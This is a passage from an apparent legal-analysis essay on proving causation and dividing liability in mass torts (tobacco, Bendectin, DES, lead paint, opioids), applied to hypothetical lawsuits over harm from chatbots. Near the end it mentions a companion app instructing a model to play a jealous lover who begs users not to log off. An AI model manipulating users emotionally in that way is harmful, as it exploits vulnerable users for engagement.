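| Strength | How many times higher is the rate among the exposed? | Cigarette smokers die of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers |
| Consistency | Do different kinds of study agree? | 36 studies linked smoking with lung cancer |
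| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one harm more than others? | Smoking raises deaths from lung cancer far more than deaths from other causes |
| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Lung cancer deaths rise in a straight line with cigarettes a day |
| Plausibility | Can biology explain it? | Nobody in the 18th century could explain why chimney sweeps got scrotal cancer, but the link was real |
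| Coherence | Does it fit what is known about the disease? | Lung cancer rose over the same period as smoking, and more men had it |
| Experiment | Does the harm fall when the exposure stops? | People give up cigarettes |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused such harm? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence against another drug in pregnancy may be enough |

Hill required none of the nine and rejected the idea of fixed rules. He asked whether any other explanation fitted the facts as well. He put strength first because a strong association is hard to explain away. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most twice that of non-smokers, and although he thought smoking was a cause, he admitted that diet or lack of exercise might explain some of the difference. He treated the ratio of the death rates as the better guide to cause, and the difference between them as the measure of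 extra deaths. A weak cause of a common illness can therefore kill more people than a strong cause of a rare one.

Hill also thought the evidence needed for action depends on the consequences of being wrong. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, but would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes. American courts do not adjust the standard of proof in this way, and they held families who sued over a morning sickness drug to the usual standard.

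### The doubling rule

Two children born with shortened or missing limbs sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug that about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States had taken. Nobody knew how a drug might cause such defects, so the plaintiffs relied on indirect evidence, including statistics. Kozinski (1995), writing for the federal appeals court in California in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, held that under California law they had to show that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk. About one birth in a thousand involves a limb defect without the drug, so the rate among exposed children had to be above two in a thousand. None of the experts said it was, and the families lost.

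The rule follows from the attributable fraction, which exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2. Kozinski wrote that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation", even if it suggests that the drug can cause defects. He admitted that the rule would leave some real victims with nothing, but a rule that let every exposed child recover damages would mostly compensate people whom the drug had not injured. He left the choice between the two to the states. A California appeal court has since adopted the rule. Tortini, a defence lawyer's blog, quotes its decision in a case about the diabetes drug Actos, in which studies had found bladder cancer rates 2.54 to 6.97 times as high among patients who took the drug.

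The rule applies only to statistics used alone. In a footnote, Kozinski described an imaginary study in which smoking raises the risk of a birth defect by 50% and drinking raises it by 80%. A woman who smokes but never drinks could compare herself with other non-drinkers, and might find that smoking more than doubles the risk for them.

The same step could help chatbot plaintiffs. In the example of ten million users, 5,000 of the 6,000 injuries would have happened anyway. If all the harm falls on the heaviest users, they might have 1,500 injuries with the product and 500 without it. RR is still 1.2 overall, but it is 3 among the heaviest users. Each of the 1,500 injured heavy users then has a two in three chance of having been injured by the product, and can meet the standard of proof. The maker would pay for 1,500 injuries although it caused 1,000, whereas it would pay for none if the harm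 were spread evenly over all users.

Ontario has a less strict version of the rule. In a 2012 case about heart valves, Justice Joan Lax presumed causation if the RR was above 2 and presumed no causation if it was lower. Either side could rebut the presumption with evidence about the individual patient.

### Why doubling can be too strict

The doubling rule treats the attributable fraction as the probability of causation. As Greenland and Robins pointed out, this leaves out cases that the exposure only brought forward. Suppose that, of the exposed people who fall ill during a study, A would have stayed well throughout the study without the exposure, B would have fallen ill later in the study, and C were unaffected by the exposure. The probability that the exposure contributed to a given case is (A + B)/(A + B + C), but the attributable fraction is only A/(A + B + C).

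Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) objects that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for particular periods after first exposure, but even good data of this kind can reveal only a change in timing, not how many people it affected. Suppose that without an exposure four people would fall ill, one in each of years 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that with it one falls ill in each of years 1, 2, 3 and 4. The exposure may have brought every illness forward by a year, and so contributed to all four, or it may have moved one person's illness from year 5 to year 1 and had no effect on the other three. The count for each year is the same in both cases.

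RR can also mislead in the other direction, because it is an average over a group and the plaintiff may differ from that group. A chapter in *Statistical Models and Causal Inference* finds a "considerable gap" between an RR above 2 and proof that an exposure caused one person's injury.

The manual that American judges consult gives reasons not to apply the doubling rule mechanically. According to Tortini, its epidemiology chapter says doubling is not a reliable guide when, for example, exposure brings a disease on earlier. The 2025 edition adds pages on genetics, and Schachtman Law quotes a passage telling judges to consider whether a genetic variant is a competing cause in the plaintiff's case. The new edition also says that the true risk does not have a 95% chance of lying within a study's 95% confidence interval. An estimated relative risk of 2.1 with an interval from 1.3 to 3.4 is weak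 evidence that the risk more than doubled, because the interval includes values well below 2.

### Blais: finding the dose that doubles the risk

The largest test of the doubling rule was *Létourneau v. JTI-MacDonald Corp* (2015), in which the Quebec Superior Court in Montreal decided two class actions against three tobacco companies. Members of the Blais class had lung cancer, throat cancer or emphysema, and members of the Létourneau class were addicted to nicotine. A 2009 Quebec law allows plaintiffs in tobacco class actions to prove causation "on the sole basis of statistical information" or from epidemiological studies. Judge Brian Riordan concluded that the Blais class did not have to prove causation for each smoker. He added that he would have considered epidemiological studies even without the law.

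Doctors testified that smoking causes most cases of each disease. Jack Siemiatycki, an epidemiologist, estimated how much a person had to have smoked before smoking was the probable cause. He measured smoking in pack-years. One pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for a year, or 7,300 cigarettes. He pooled published studies to estimate how risk rises with pack-years, found the amount at which RR passes 2, and estimated how many patients in Quebec had smoked more than that.

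In the simplest model, relative risk (RR) rises in a straight line with pack-years, so RR = 1 + b × d, where d is the number of pack-years and b is the increase in RR from each one. RR reaches 2 when d is 1/b. Siemiatycki put this critical amount at about four pack-years for lung cancer, which would make b about 0.25.

The plaintiffs rounded this up to five. Kenneth Mundt, an epidemiologist testifying for one of the companies, said the literature showed little or no excess risk below 10 to 15 pack-years. Riordan chose 12, which removed about 25,000 people from the class. On the straight-line version, the relative risk at 12 pack-years is 4 and the probability of causation is 75%, so his cutoff left a wide margin. *Estimating the proportion of cases of lung cancer legally attributable to smoking*, a later account of the method by Siemiatycki, Karp and colleagues, puts the threshold between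 3 and 11 pack-years and reports that more than 90% of Quebec's lung cancer cases exceed the top of that range.

The companies objected that Siemiatycki had invented the method for the trial, and he admitted that he had. Riordan replied that a civil court needs a probable answer, not one that meets the standards of a scientific journal. He was irritated that the companies' experts criticised the calculation without offering one of their own. In his view, once the plaintiffs' evidence supported an inference of causation, the companies had to prove that the facts were different.

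Riordan's answer to another of their objections is less convincing. Pack-years ignore how long ago a person stopped smoking, although the risk falls after quitting. He reasoned that smokers whose bodies had healed would not have been diagnosed and so would not be in the class. But the class would include a former smoker who got lung cancer for some other reason. This error was probably tolerable because smoking causes about 90% of lung cancers, though it could decide a case about a product with an RR near 2.

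Riordan was more cautious about emphysema. Siemiatycki estimated 46,172 cases but thought the true number might be as low as half that, so Riordan used 23,086.

The plaintiffs also had to link the smoking to the companies' misconduct. The companies wanted proof that class members would not have smoked if they had known the truth. Riordan required only that the smoking be a logical, direct and immediate result of the misconduct, even if it had other causes, and found that it was. He awarded the Blais class C$6.86 billion, or about C$15.5 billion with interest. Cancer patients who had started smoking before 1976 were to get C$100,000 each before interest, and those who started later were to get C$80,000.

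### Létourneau: addiction without compensation

The addicted smokers had an easier case in one respect, because only tobacco causes tobacco dependence. They numbered about 918,000 and claimed C$5,000 each in moral damages, which compensate for suffering rather than lost money (Lavery's *Historic Quebec lawsuit against tobacco companies*).

Riordan still had to decide who was addicted. The plaintiffs' expert said that dependence takes about four years to develop and that 95% of daily smokers have it to some degree. Riordan doubted that smoking one cigarette a day was enough to indicate dependence. A 2005 national survey showed that Quebec smokers averaged about 16 a day. He supposed that dependence begins somewhat below that average, so he set the threshold at 15 cigarettes a day. He more or less admitted that this was a guess, but the companies had offered no figure of their own.

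He then found the companies liable but awarded the class no moral damages, because the evidence did not establish the total of the members' claims accurately enough. Lung cancer is a grave injury to anyone who has it, but the harm from addiction varies, since one smoker may be desperate to stop while another has never tried. He awarded C$131 million in punitive damages but refused to distribute it because it came to about C$130 a person.

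A class of dependent chatbot users could easily end up in the same position. A court might accept a certain number of hours of use a day as a rough threshold for dependency, but an average measure of harm might not satisfy a judge if some members had lost jobs and friends while others had lost only sleep.

In 2019 the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld nearly all of the judgment but recalculated the interest, which reduced the total to roughly C$13.5 billion. The companies sought creditor protection within weeks, and six years of negotiation followed. In March 2025 an Ontario judge approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion, which also ended the provinces' own suits. The provinces and territories receive most of the money. About C$4 billion goes to the Blais class, and C$2.5 billion goes to smokers elsewhere in Canada who have the same diseases and must also have smoked at least 12 pack-years. The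 addicted smokers get no individual payments.

### Laws that let governments prove a total

Florida's 1994 law changed the rules for suits to recover the costs of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Tobacco companies could no longer argue that smokers had knowingly taken the risk, and the state could prove both causation and damages statistically. The usual method applies the population attributable fraction to medical spending. If 30% of patients smoke and each costs 40% more to treat than a comparable non-smoker, smoking accounts for 0.12/1.12 of the bill, or about 11%.

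The law also let Florida sue without naming the patients. In 1996 the Florida Supreme Court upheld most of the law but struck down this part, because a company could not challenge the claim that its products had made patients ill if it did not know who they were. Florida settled for $11.3 billion in 1997, before a jury could weigh the statistics. In 1998, 46 other states settled together for about $206 billion over 25 years.

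British Columbia went further with its Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act, which lets the province sue for the total cost of treating smokers without identifying any of them or proving what made any of them ill. The province must prove that a company breached a duty to people who might smoke, that cigarettes can cause disease, and that cigarettes were on sale in the province during the breach. The court must then presume that people who smoked that company's cigarettes would not have smoked them without the breach, and that smoking made some of them ill or put them at risk.

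The court works out the total cost and divides it among the companies by their share of the market, a method that American courts developed for suits against makers of the drug DES. If cigarettes cost the province C$500 million a year, a company with 40% of sales would owe C$200 million for each year. The company can reduce this amount by proving that its breach did not cause some of the smoking or the disease.

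These presumptions matter more than the permission to use statistics. Epidemiology can show that smoking causes cancer, but not how many people would have smoked if the companies had been honest. The Act makes the companies prove that number, and whichever side has to prove it will probably lose on that point. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the Act over the companies' objection that this was unfair. It held that a legislature may change the burden of proof and that judges remained free to weigh the evidence. The Quebec Court of Appeal upheld Quebec's version in *Imperial Tobacco Canada Limited v. Attorney-General of Quebec* (2015).

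Another dispute was over whether Philip Morris International could have the province's health databases, with names removed, so that its experts could test the calculations. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that it could not, because the Act protects individuals' health records and the databases consisted of such records, even without the names. The company could still obtain any data that the province's own experts relied on, and it could ask the court for records from a representative sample of patients. A defendant can therefore check the province's study, but will find it harder to carry out a different one.

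The province's case settled in 2025 before any trial, so no court has applied the presumptions to an actual total. In 2024 British Columbia introduced a bill, aimed partly at social media, to extend the approach to other harmful products, but shelved it a few weeks later after talks with the large platforms. Under a similar law for chatbots, a government would not have to prove which users were harmed, but it would still need a credible total.

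### American courts without such a law

In *Laborers Local 17 v. Philip Morris* (1999), union health funds in New York sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating their members. The funds said the companies' lies had kept them from discouraging smoking. The federal appeals court in New York held that the funds' loss was too indirect. To calculate it, a court would have to estimate how many members would have quit smoking if the funds had run better programmes and how much less treatment they would then have needed, and the statistics on smoking and cancer did not help with either estimate.

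*McLaughlin v. American Tobacco* (2008) began before Judge Jack Weinstein, who had proposed paying all the Agent Orange claimants from one calculated total. He allowed smokers of "light" cigarettes to sue together for $800 billion. They claimed the companies had deceived them into thinking the cigarettes were safer. The appeals court reversed him because some smokers might have chosen light cigarettes for the taste, so each would have to show that he had relied on the deception. The court also objected to estimating total damages before identifying who was entitled to them, because the companies might then pay for more harm than they had caused.

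The US Supreme Court has since been more willing to accept statistical evidence. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), it let workers at a pork plant use average times from a sample to prove unpaid hours, because each worker could have used the same sample in an individual suit. By that reasoning, a whole class of injured users might be able to rely on a study with an RR above 2. They could not rely on a study with an RR of 1.2 alone, even if they were almost certain that the chatbot had harmed somebody.

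### What would be the pack-year of chatbot use?

Siemiatycki could sort the patients because one cigarette is much like another, so pack-years measure roughly the same thing in everyone. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) defines dose as the amount of a substance that has entered the body, made up of the magnitude and duration of the exposure. A chatbot provider's records can show the duration in hours, but magnitude is harder to measure, because two people may each spend three hours a day with the same chatbot, one practising French and the other planning a suicide.

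The obvious remedy, counting only the dangerous conversations, would produce the smooth gradient Hill hoped to see even if a chatbot had no effect on anyone. The people most at risk of suicide will probably talk to it about suicide most often, and their suicide rate will be the highest. Cigarettes were different, since impending cancer did not lead people to smoke more.

A better measure of dose would be how many more harmful replies the chatbot gave than a safer version of the model would have given. Researchers could estimate this by giving that version the user's actual messages and comparing the replies. If the original encouraged suicide in 30 replies and the safer version would have done so in two, the dose is 28. Courts considering a defect also ask what the missing safeguard would have changed. The comparison becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on, because the user's later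 messages depend on the original chatbot's earlier replies, and the user might never have written them to the safer version.

Even a good count of exposure to chatbots might not predict harm as pack-years do. The harm from cigarettes accumulates over decades, while a single chatbot reply at the wrong moment could matter more than months of gloomy conversation. Some use may also protect people, so the relative risk could be below 1 for light users and above 2 for the heaviest. In that case a threshold would be more useful than an average, but researchers would have to find it from the data rather than assume that risk rises in a straight line with use.

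Riordan accepted a rough measure, and another judge might too. But he had dozens of studies showing how the risk of lung cancer rises with smoking, and his choice of 12 pack-years rather than five affected the size of the class much more than the case for causation. If a chatbot's average relative risk is 1.2, the choice of dose measure could determine whether any plaintiff's relative risk exceeds 2.

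## DES and lead paint: dividing liability when the maker is unknown

British Columbia took the idea of dividing liability by market share from American lawsuits over diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed from 1947 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Between 1.5 and 3 million American women took it, and some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer at least ten years after birth.

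The daughters had strong evidence that DES could cause the cancer. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues compared eight young women who had it with 32 who did not. Seven of the eight women's mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 mothers had. Because the cancer was rare in young women, a daughter who had it could usually show that DES was the probable cause in her own case. But she could rarely find out who had made her mother's pills. DES was not patented, all its makers used the same formula, and pharmacists handed out whatever brand they had in stock. By the time the cancer appeared, the records were usually gone.

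### Sharing the bill for DES

Judith Sindell sued eleven drug companies in California after surgeons removed a malignant tumour from her bladder. She could not say which of them, if any, had made the DES pills. An earlier California case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), gave her a possible argument. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so the court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the pellet was not his. Both hunters were in court, but only five of the roughly 200 companies that had made DES were still defendants when Sindell's case reached the state's highest court, so all five may have had no part in her injury.

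*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980) adapted the hunters' rule. If a plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each must pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already been dismissed from the case after showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

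Suppose DES injured 1,000 women, each with losses of $1 million, and four companies made all of it. Company A had 40% of sales, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. A pays each woman $400,000, or $400 million altogether. Most of that money goes to women whom A's pills did not injure. But A's pills probably injured about 400 of the women, so A would have paid about the same total if perfect records had let every woman sue the company responsible.

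Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very likely played no part in the plaintiff's injury. That is true of all four companies in the example. The plaintiffs' lawyers had called the problem "a mere matching of plaintiffs and defendants". Some company's DES had injured each woman, and each company had presumably injured someone.

In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California ruled that the plaintiff bears the loss when one of the drug's makers is missing. Liability is several, meaning that each company owes only its own share. If D, which sold a tenth of the drug, has gone bankrupt, a woman with $1 million in damages collects only $900,000. Under joint liability, she could have collected the whole $1 million from C, which sold a fifth of the drug. The plaintiff suggested scaling up the remaining companies' shares,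 which would raise A's payment from $400,000 to about $444,000. The court refused because A would then be paying for harm done by D's pills. It also ruled that nobody can sue for fraud on a market-share theory, since fraud depends on what a particular company knew.

New York had nearly 500 DES suits pending when its chief judge, Wachtler, set out the state's rule in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). He based each company's share on the national market, because California's courts had spent years trying to calculate shares of local markets before settling on national figures. He also held companies liable even if they could prove that they had not made the pills in question. If a mother remembered taking red pills and A had made only white ones, A would owe her daughter nothing in California but $400,000 in New York. Wachtler thought it would be a windfall for a company to avoid paying just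 because its pills were easy to recognise.

He accepted that payments in New York would not match the harm done there. A company with 5% of national sales and no customers in the state would still owe 5% of every judgment. He based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large, so New York's rule comes closer than the others to making companies pay for harm to a population. Each plaintiff still had to have an injury that DES had caused.

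Wachtler compared these rules with those of Washington and Wisconsin. Missouri and Iowa had refused to help daughters who could not identify the maker.

| State | What sets a company's share | Can it escape by showing that its pills did not injure the plaintiff? | Do the others make up for missing companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Its share of the relevant market | Yes | No |
| New York | Its share of the national market | No | No |
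| Washington | An equal share, unless it proves a smaller one | Yes | Yes, those that cannot prove their share |
| Wisconsin | The jury's view of its fault and the risk it created, with market share as one factor | Yes | Yes |

### Why most courts refused the rule for lead paint

Lead paint seemed to present the same problem. Several companies made white lead carbonate, the powdered pigment that gave paint its covering power. Young children swallowed flakes and dust from old paint, and the lead damaged their brains. The federal government banned lead paint in homes in 1978, but it remained on the walls of millions of homes. A poisoned child could rarely find out which company had made the pigment in the paint.

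Most courts nevertheless refused to divide liability by market share, partly because nobody knew when the paint had been applied. In *Santiago v. Sherwin-Williams* (1993), which a federal appeals court decided under Massachusetts law, the building had been painted with layers of lead paint at unknown dates between 1917 and 1970. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, the possible dates spanned about a century. A DES daughter knew to within nine months when her mother had taken the pills, so a company that was not selling DES at that time could clear itself. Few pigment makers could do the same, because the paint could have been applied at any time over many decades.

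The long period also made it hard to say what a company's share was. A company that made a fifth of all white lead pigment for seven years, and none before or after, would have a 2% share over seventy years if total sales were steady. But the chance that it made the pigment in a particular coat of paint is either 20% or zero, depending on the year, so the 2% figure is wrong for every coat. The errors might cancel out over thousands of houses, but the company could not use the date to defend itself in any one case.

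The Pennsylvania court also found that lead pigments differed in chemical form and in how much lead a child's body would absorb. Sales are a fair measure of harm only if every unit sold is equally dangerous. If two companies sell the same amount of pigment, but one company's puts twice as much lead into children's blood, that company does two thirds of the harm and pays for half of it. According to Lexplug's *Brenner v. American Cyanamid Co*, a New York appeals court relied partly on these differences when it refused to extend the state's DES rule to lead.

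The companies also argued that lead gets into children from water, soil and food, and that learning difficulties have many causes besides lead. This objection concerns whether lead paint injured the child at all, so no way of dividing liability among companies could answer it.

### Wisconsin's exception

Shortly before Wisconsin's highest court took up the question, ABA Journal's *The National Pulse* quoted a lawyer who favoured such claims and called the state "the last, best hope". The plaintiff, Steven Thomas, had suffered lead poisoning as a small child in Milwaukee, where he lived in houses built in 1900 and 1905. Two landlords' insurers had paid him about $324,000, but he also wanted to sue the companies that made the lead pigment.

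The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005) let the plaintiff sue without identifying the maker, under the risk contribution rule that the state had adopted for DES in 1984. He had to show only that a company had made or marketed white lead carbonate at some time while the houses where he had lived existed. The company then had to prove that it had not made or marketed the pigment during that period or in that area, and it would lose if the records that might have cleared it no longer existed. The majority had little sympathy with the companies' complaint about the length of the period, which it saw as a request to be excused because they had "got away with it for too long".

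The majority distinguished three ways products can be uniform. They may be interchangeable in use, be impossible to tell apart, or carry the same risk. White lead carbonate came in three chemical forms, but Thomas's toxicologist said the differences did not affect how much lead the body absorbed. On that evidence, the majority found the pigment uniform in all three senses.

Under risk contribution, Thomas still had to prove that white lead carbonate had injured him. In 2007, a Milwaukee jury found that it had not.

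In 2011 Wisconsin's legislature restricted risk contribution to products like DES, and two years later it tried to apply the restriction to suits already under way. According to Justia's summary of *Gibson v. Am. Cyanamid Co* (2014), a federal appeals court held that risk contribution did not violate the companies' right to due process under the US Constitution, and that the state constitution protected the pending suits from the restriction. About 170 people had sued in the six years between *Thomas* and the 2011 law.

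The first three plaintiffs went to trial together, and in 2019 a jury awarded them $2 million each. The same appeals court overturned the awards in *Burton v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours and Company* (St. Eve, 2021). The trial judge had let the jury hold companies liable for selling paint that contained another company's pigment. This greatly lengthened the period for which DuPont could be liable, because it had made the pigment, white lead carbonate, only from 1917 to 1924 but had sold paint containing it until 1966. St. Eve held that risk contribution covered only companies that made the pigment, reasoning that a paint company does not market pigment just as a bookseller does not market paper.

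The plaintiffs also argued that the companies should have warned buyers. Their lawyers told the jury that parents in the 1920s to 1950s would never have bought lead paint if they had known what it did to children. This is plausible, but the plaintiffs offered no evidence of how warnings would have changed what people bought, and St. Eve held that they had failed to prove causation. Under risk contribution, the plaintiffs did not have to identify the maker, but they still had to prove what would have happened without the defect.

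The last error concerned the size of the injuries. James Besunder, a doctor who treats children with lead poisoning, testified that each plaintiff had lost at least ten IQ points. He took this figure from studies of other children with raised lead levels. He had not examined the plaintiffs and did not know what their IQs would otherwise have been. St. Eve held that the trial judge should have checked the method's reliability before letting the jury hear the estimate, though she did not rule the method out. She accepted Besunder's opinion that lead had caused the brain damage, because he had compared the plaintiffs' test results with known patterns in poisoned children and looked for other causes in their medical records.

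Chatbot plaintiffs could run into the same difficulty. If a good experiment found that heavy use of a chatbot reduced people's sleep by an average of 30 minutes a night, researchers could multiply that by the number of heavy users to estimate the total sleep lost. But some users might have lost two hours and others none. A witness who relied on the average to tell a jury that one plaintiff had lost 30 minutes a night would be doing much the same thing as Besunder.

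Plaintiffs won three verdicts in these federal suits under the most generous rule in the country, but none survived. After the appeal, the trial judge ended the three cases in the companies' favour in 2022, according to Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog. Justia's *Allen v. Armstrong Containers Inc* (2024) reports that the appeals court then largely upheld judgments against the remaining plaintiffs.

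### Public nuisance without a house or a child

Governments tried to avoid having to identify the maker by suing for public nuisance. Rhode Island sued the pigment companies in 1999, and in 2006 a jury found three of them liable. The judge had told the jurors to decide whether the lead pigment in buildings across the state, taken together, was a public nuisance, and whether each company's conduct had been a substantial factor in creating it. They did not need to find any company's pigment in any particular building. The state estimated that the cleanup would cost about $2.4 billion.

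In *State v. Lead Industries Association* (2008), the Rhode Island Supreme Court reversed the verdict. It held that a public nuisance must interfere with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a river or a highway, and that a child's right not to be poisoned at home is an individual right. It also held that a defendant must have controlled the thing causing the nuisance when the damage occurred, and the companies had lost control of the pigment when they sold it.

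Ten California cities and counties did better in 2014, when a trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and making them safe. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld most of the decision. The court treated housing as an essential community resource, much like the water supply, so lead in homes could interfere with a public right. It did not require proof that the companies controlled the paint.

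These governments argued that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, so they did not have to prove whose pigment was on which wall. They did have to show that the promotion was a substantial factor in bringing lead paint into homes. The court inferred this from the advertising, since the companies had paid for campaigns to increase the use of lead paint and people had gone on using it. But it found no evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, and considered it too speculative to attribute later painting to the earlier advertisements. The trial judge then limited the fund to homes built before 1951, which reduced it to $409 million. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

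The inference about advertising is similar to the one that failed in *Burton*. In both cases the court had to consider what paint people would have chosen decades earlier if the companies had behaved differently. The California governments could point to actual campaigns, while the Wisconsin plaintiffs could only appeal to common sense about warnings that nobody had given. The governments probably also benefited from having to explain the use of lead paint in general rather than in three particular houses.

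The fund was based on the cost of repairing houses, so the judge did not need to know how many children lead had injured or how badly. A state suing over a chatbot would find it harder to avoid that count, because a company can withdraw or change a chatbot within days, while old paint stays on the wall until somebody removes it. Most of the remaining cost would be for treating people, and estimating it would require an estimate of how many people the chatbot harmed.

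Rhode Island's control requirement would be much easier to meet in a chatbot case, since OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls and can change it at any time. The public right requirement would be harder to meet. A court that followed Rhode Island could say that a harmful conversation injures only the person who has it, so even a million of them would be private injuries. Florida would need an answer like California's, perhaps that widespread harm to children also damages schools and public health.

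### When nobody knows which chatbot it was

Market share liability is for cases where the plaintiff can't identify which company made the product. Mosk noted that drug manufacturers kept no records of who took their pills. A chatbot company's account records, however, usually show whether a person used its chatbot.

Dividing liability by market share doesn't help a user who can't prove that the product caused the injury. Suppose the same four companies make the invented product whose users suffer 6,000 injuries, 5,000 of which would have happened anyway. The chance that the product caused any one user's injury is one in six. Because A has 40% of the market, the chance that A's product caused it is only one in fifteen. The user would lose even in Wisconsin or New York, because both states require proof that the product caused the injury.

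The arithmetic behind *Sindell* does seem to support a bolder rule. If courts can divide liability according to the chance that each company made the pill, they could also reduce it according to the chance that no company caused the injury, much as Judge Weinstein proposed for the Agent Orange veterans. Each of the 6,000 users would then receive about $167,000 for a $1 million loss, and A would pay about $67,000 of that.

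But Mosk's main reason for helping Sindell was that, between an innocent plaintiff and negligent companies, the companies should bear the cost. Every DES daughter in the four-company example was the victim of one of the companies, while five in six of the injured users are not victims of any company, so it is much harder to say that they deserve the companies' money. A court could still adopt the rule to make companies pay for the harm they do, but it would need a different justification from the one in *Sindell*.

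In some cases the maker of the chatbot might be uncertain, such as when a person talked to several chatbots in the weeks before a crisis. If the logs survive, a jury can read what each one wrote, which is far better evidence than the companies' national sales. If the user has deleted the logs, a payment or an email may still identify the company, but neither that nor market share can show what the chatbot wrote.

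Open-weight models are closer to DES. Their developers publish them for anyone to download and run privately, without an account. If the computer is later lost or wiped, nobody may know which model a person used. But there may be no sales from which to calculate market share, and download counts are a poor substitute, since one copy may serve one person or a million. Other people also alter these models and publish their own versions, sometimes after removing safeguards.

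A small company may also build a companion app on a larger company's model, and change suppliers without telling its users. *Burton* is a weak analogy for this arrangement. The model would be the pigment and the app the paint, so risk contribution would reach only the companies that make models. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that the pigment was already toxic when it left the factory and that mixing it into paint could only dilute it. An app can make a model more dangerous, for example by instructing it to play a jealous lover who begs the user not to log off. The user can identify the app and sue its maker under the ordinary rules. Only the model's supplier might be unknown, and the app company's bills would probably show which company it was.

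### A share of what?

Chatbots are uniform in some of the senses that mattered in *Thomas*. Many people would use one in place of another to draft a letter, and a reader may not be able to tell which chatbot wrote a paragraph. But chatbots do not all carry the same risk, whereas a milligram of DES was equally dangerous whoever made it. Two chatbots may respond quite differently to the same suicidal message, and a company may change its chatbot's behaviour from one month to the next. The original eight plaintiffs against OpenAI all blame GPT-4o in particular, so it would be awkward for them to argue that chatbots are alike.

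The choice of how to measure market share would matter too. It could arise even where the logs identify every company, because market share can also limit what a known company owes, as it did for Meta in New Mexico. As an invented example, suppose two companies have to divide damages of $10 million. One runs a general assistant that many people use briefly, and the other runs a companion app that fewer people use for hours.

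| Measure of share | Assistant's share | Companion app's share | Assistant pays | Companion app pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90% | 10% | $9 million | $1 million |
| Hours of use | 60% | 40% | $6 million | $4 million |
| Conversations flagged as risky | 30% | 70% | $3 million | $7 million |

Dividing liability by number of users would give a person who asks for one recipe the same weight as a person who talks to a chatbot all night. Dividing it by hours of use would leave out what the conversations were about. Counts of flagged conversations partly reflect distress that users already had. Each company also decides what to flag, so a company that looked harder for users in danger would increase its own share of the liability.

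The fairest measure would multiply each company's hours of use by the extra injuries its chatbot causes per hour. If the companion app causes three times as many per hour as the assistant, the ratio is 60 × 1 to 40 × 3, and the assistant should pay a third. DES cases did not need this step because the risk per milligram was the same for every company. For chatbots, someone would have to measure each product's extra risk, and a study that could do so would already show roughly how many injuries each company had caused.

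## Opioids: proving a public harm with shipment data and regression

States, counties, cities and Native American tribes have brought most of the more than 3,000 suits over opioids, the family of painkillers that includes oxycodone, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026). The defendants made the pills, distributed them or sold them in pharmacies. Many of the governments sued for public nuisance and asked for money to repair the damage to a whole community. They therefore had to show that the companies' misconduct had raised the total number of addicted residents, but not which company had caused which resident's addiction. Unlike the lead paint plaintiffs, they could use a federal record of where the product went as evidence.

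### From a sales visit to an overdose

The governments said misconduct had led to harm in two ways. Manufacturers played down the risk of addiction, so doctors prescribed more. Distributors and pharmacies filled orders and prescriptions that should have made them suspicious. Either way, more pills reached the county. Some patients became addicted to pills their doctors had prescribed, and other pills reached people without a prescription, which lawyers call diversion. Addiction led to overdoses, and the county paid for ambulances, treatment and foster care.

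A defendant could dispute any step. It could argue that doctors might have prescribed as much without the marketing, because medical opinion was already moving towards treating pain more aggressively. It could blame dealers and thieves, rather than the companies, for diverting the pills. It could also point out that deaths kept rising after prescribing peaked around 2012, because many users had moved to heroin and then to illegal fentanyl, which these companies did not sell. The governments replied that many of those users had started on pills.

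Hardly anyone disputed the harm itself. According to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), fatal drug overdoses in Cabell County, where Huntington is the largest city, rose from 16.6 per 100,000 people in 2001 to 213.9 in 2017, almost a thirteenfold increase. A change that large is clear without a regression, and the regressions were used to estimate how much of it was due to the pills.

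### What the shipment records could show

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) keeps a database called ARCOS, to which manufacturers and distributors must report their sales of controlled drugs such as oxycodone, including the buyer, date and quantity. In May 2018, Dan Polster, the Ohio judge overseeing the federal opioid suits, ordered the agency to hand over the national data for 2006 to 2014, according to Neural IT's *Judge Polster Overseeing the ‘Opioid Litigation’ Orders DEA to Divulge Data*.

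The records stop at the pharmacy, so they cannot show who took a pill. But a county can add up all the pills its pharmacies received, see which companies shipped them, and compare the total with the overdoses recorded on death certificates. Economists made the comparison with regression, a method of estimating how one quantity changes with another while holding other measured quantities fixed. A simple version is:

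overdose death rate = a + b × pills per resident + c × local conditions + error

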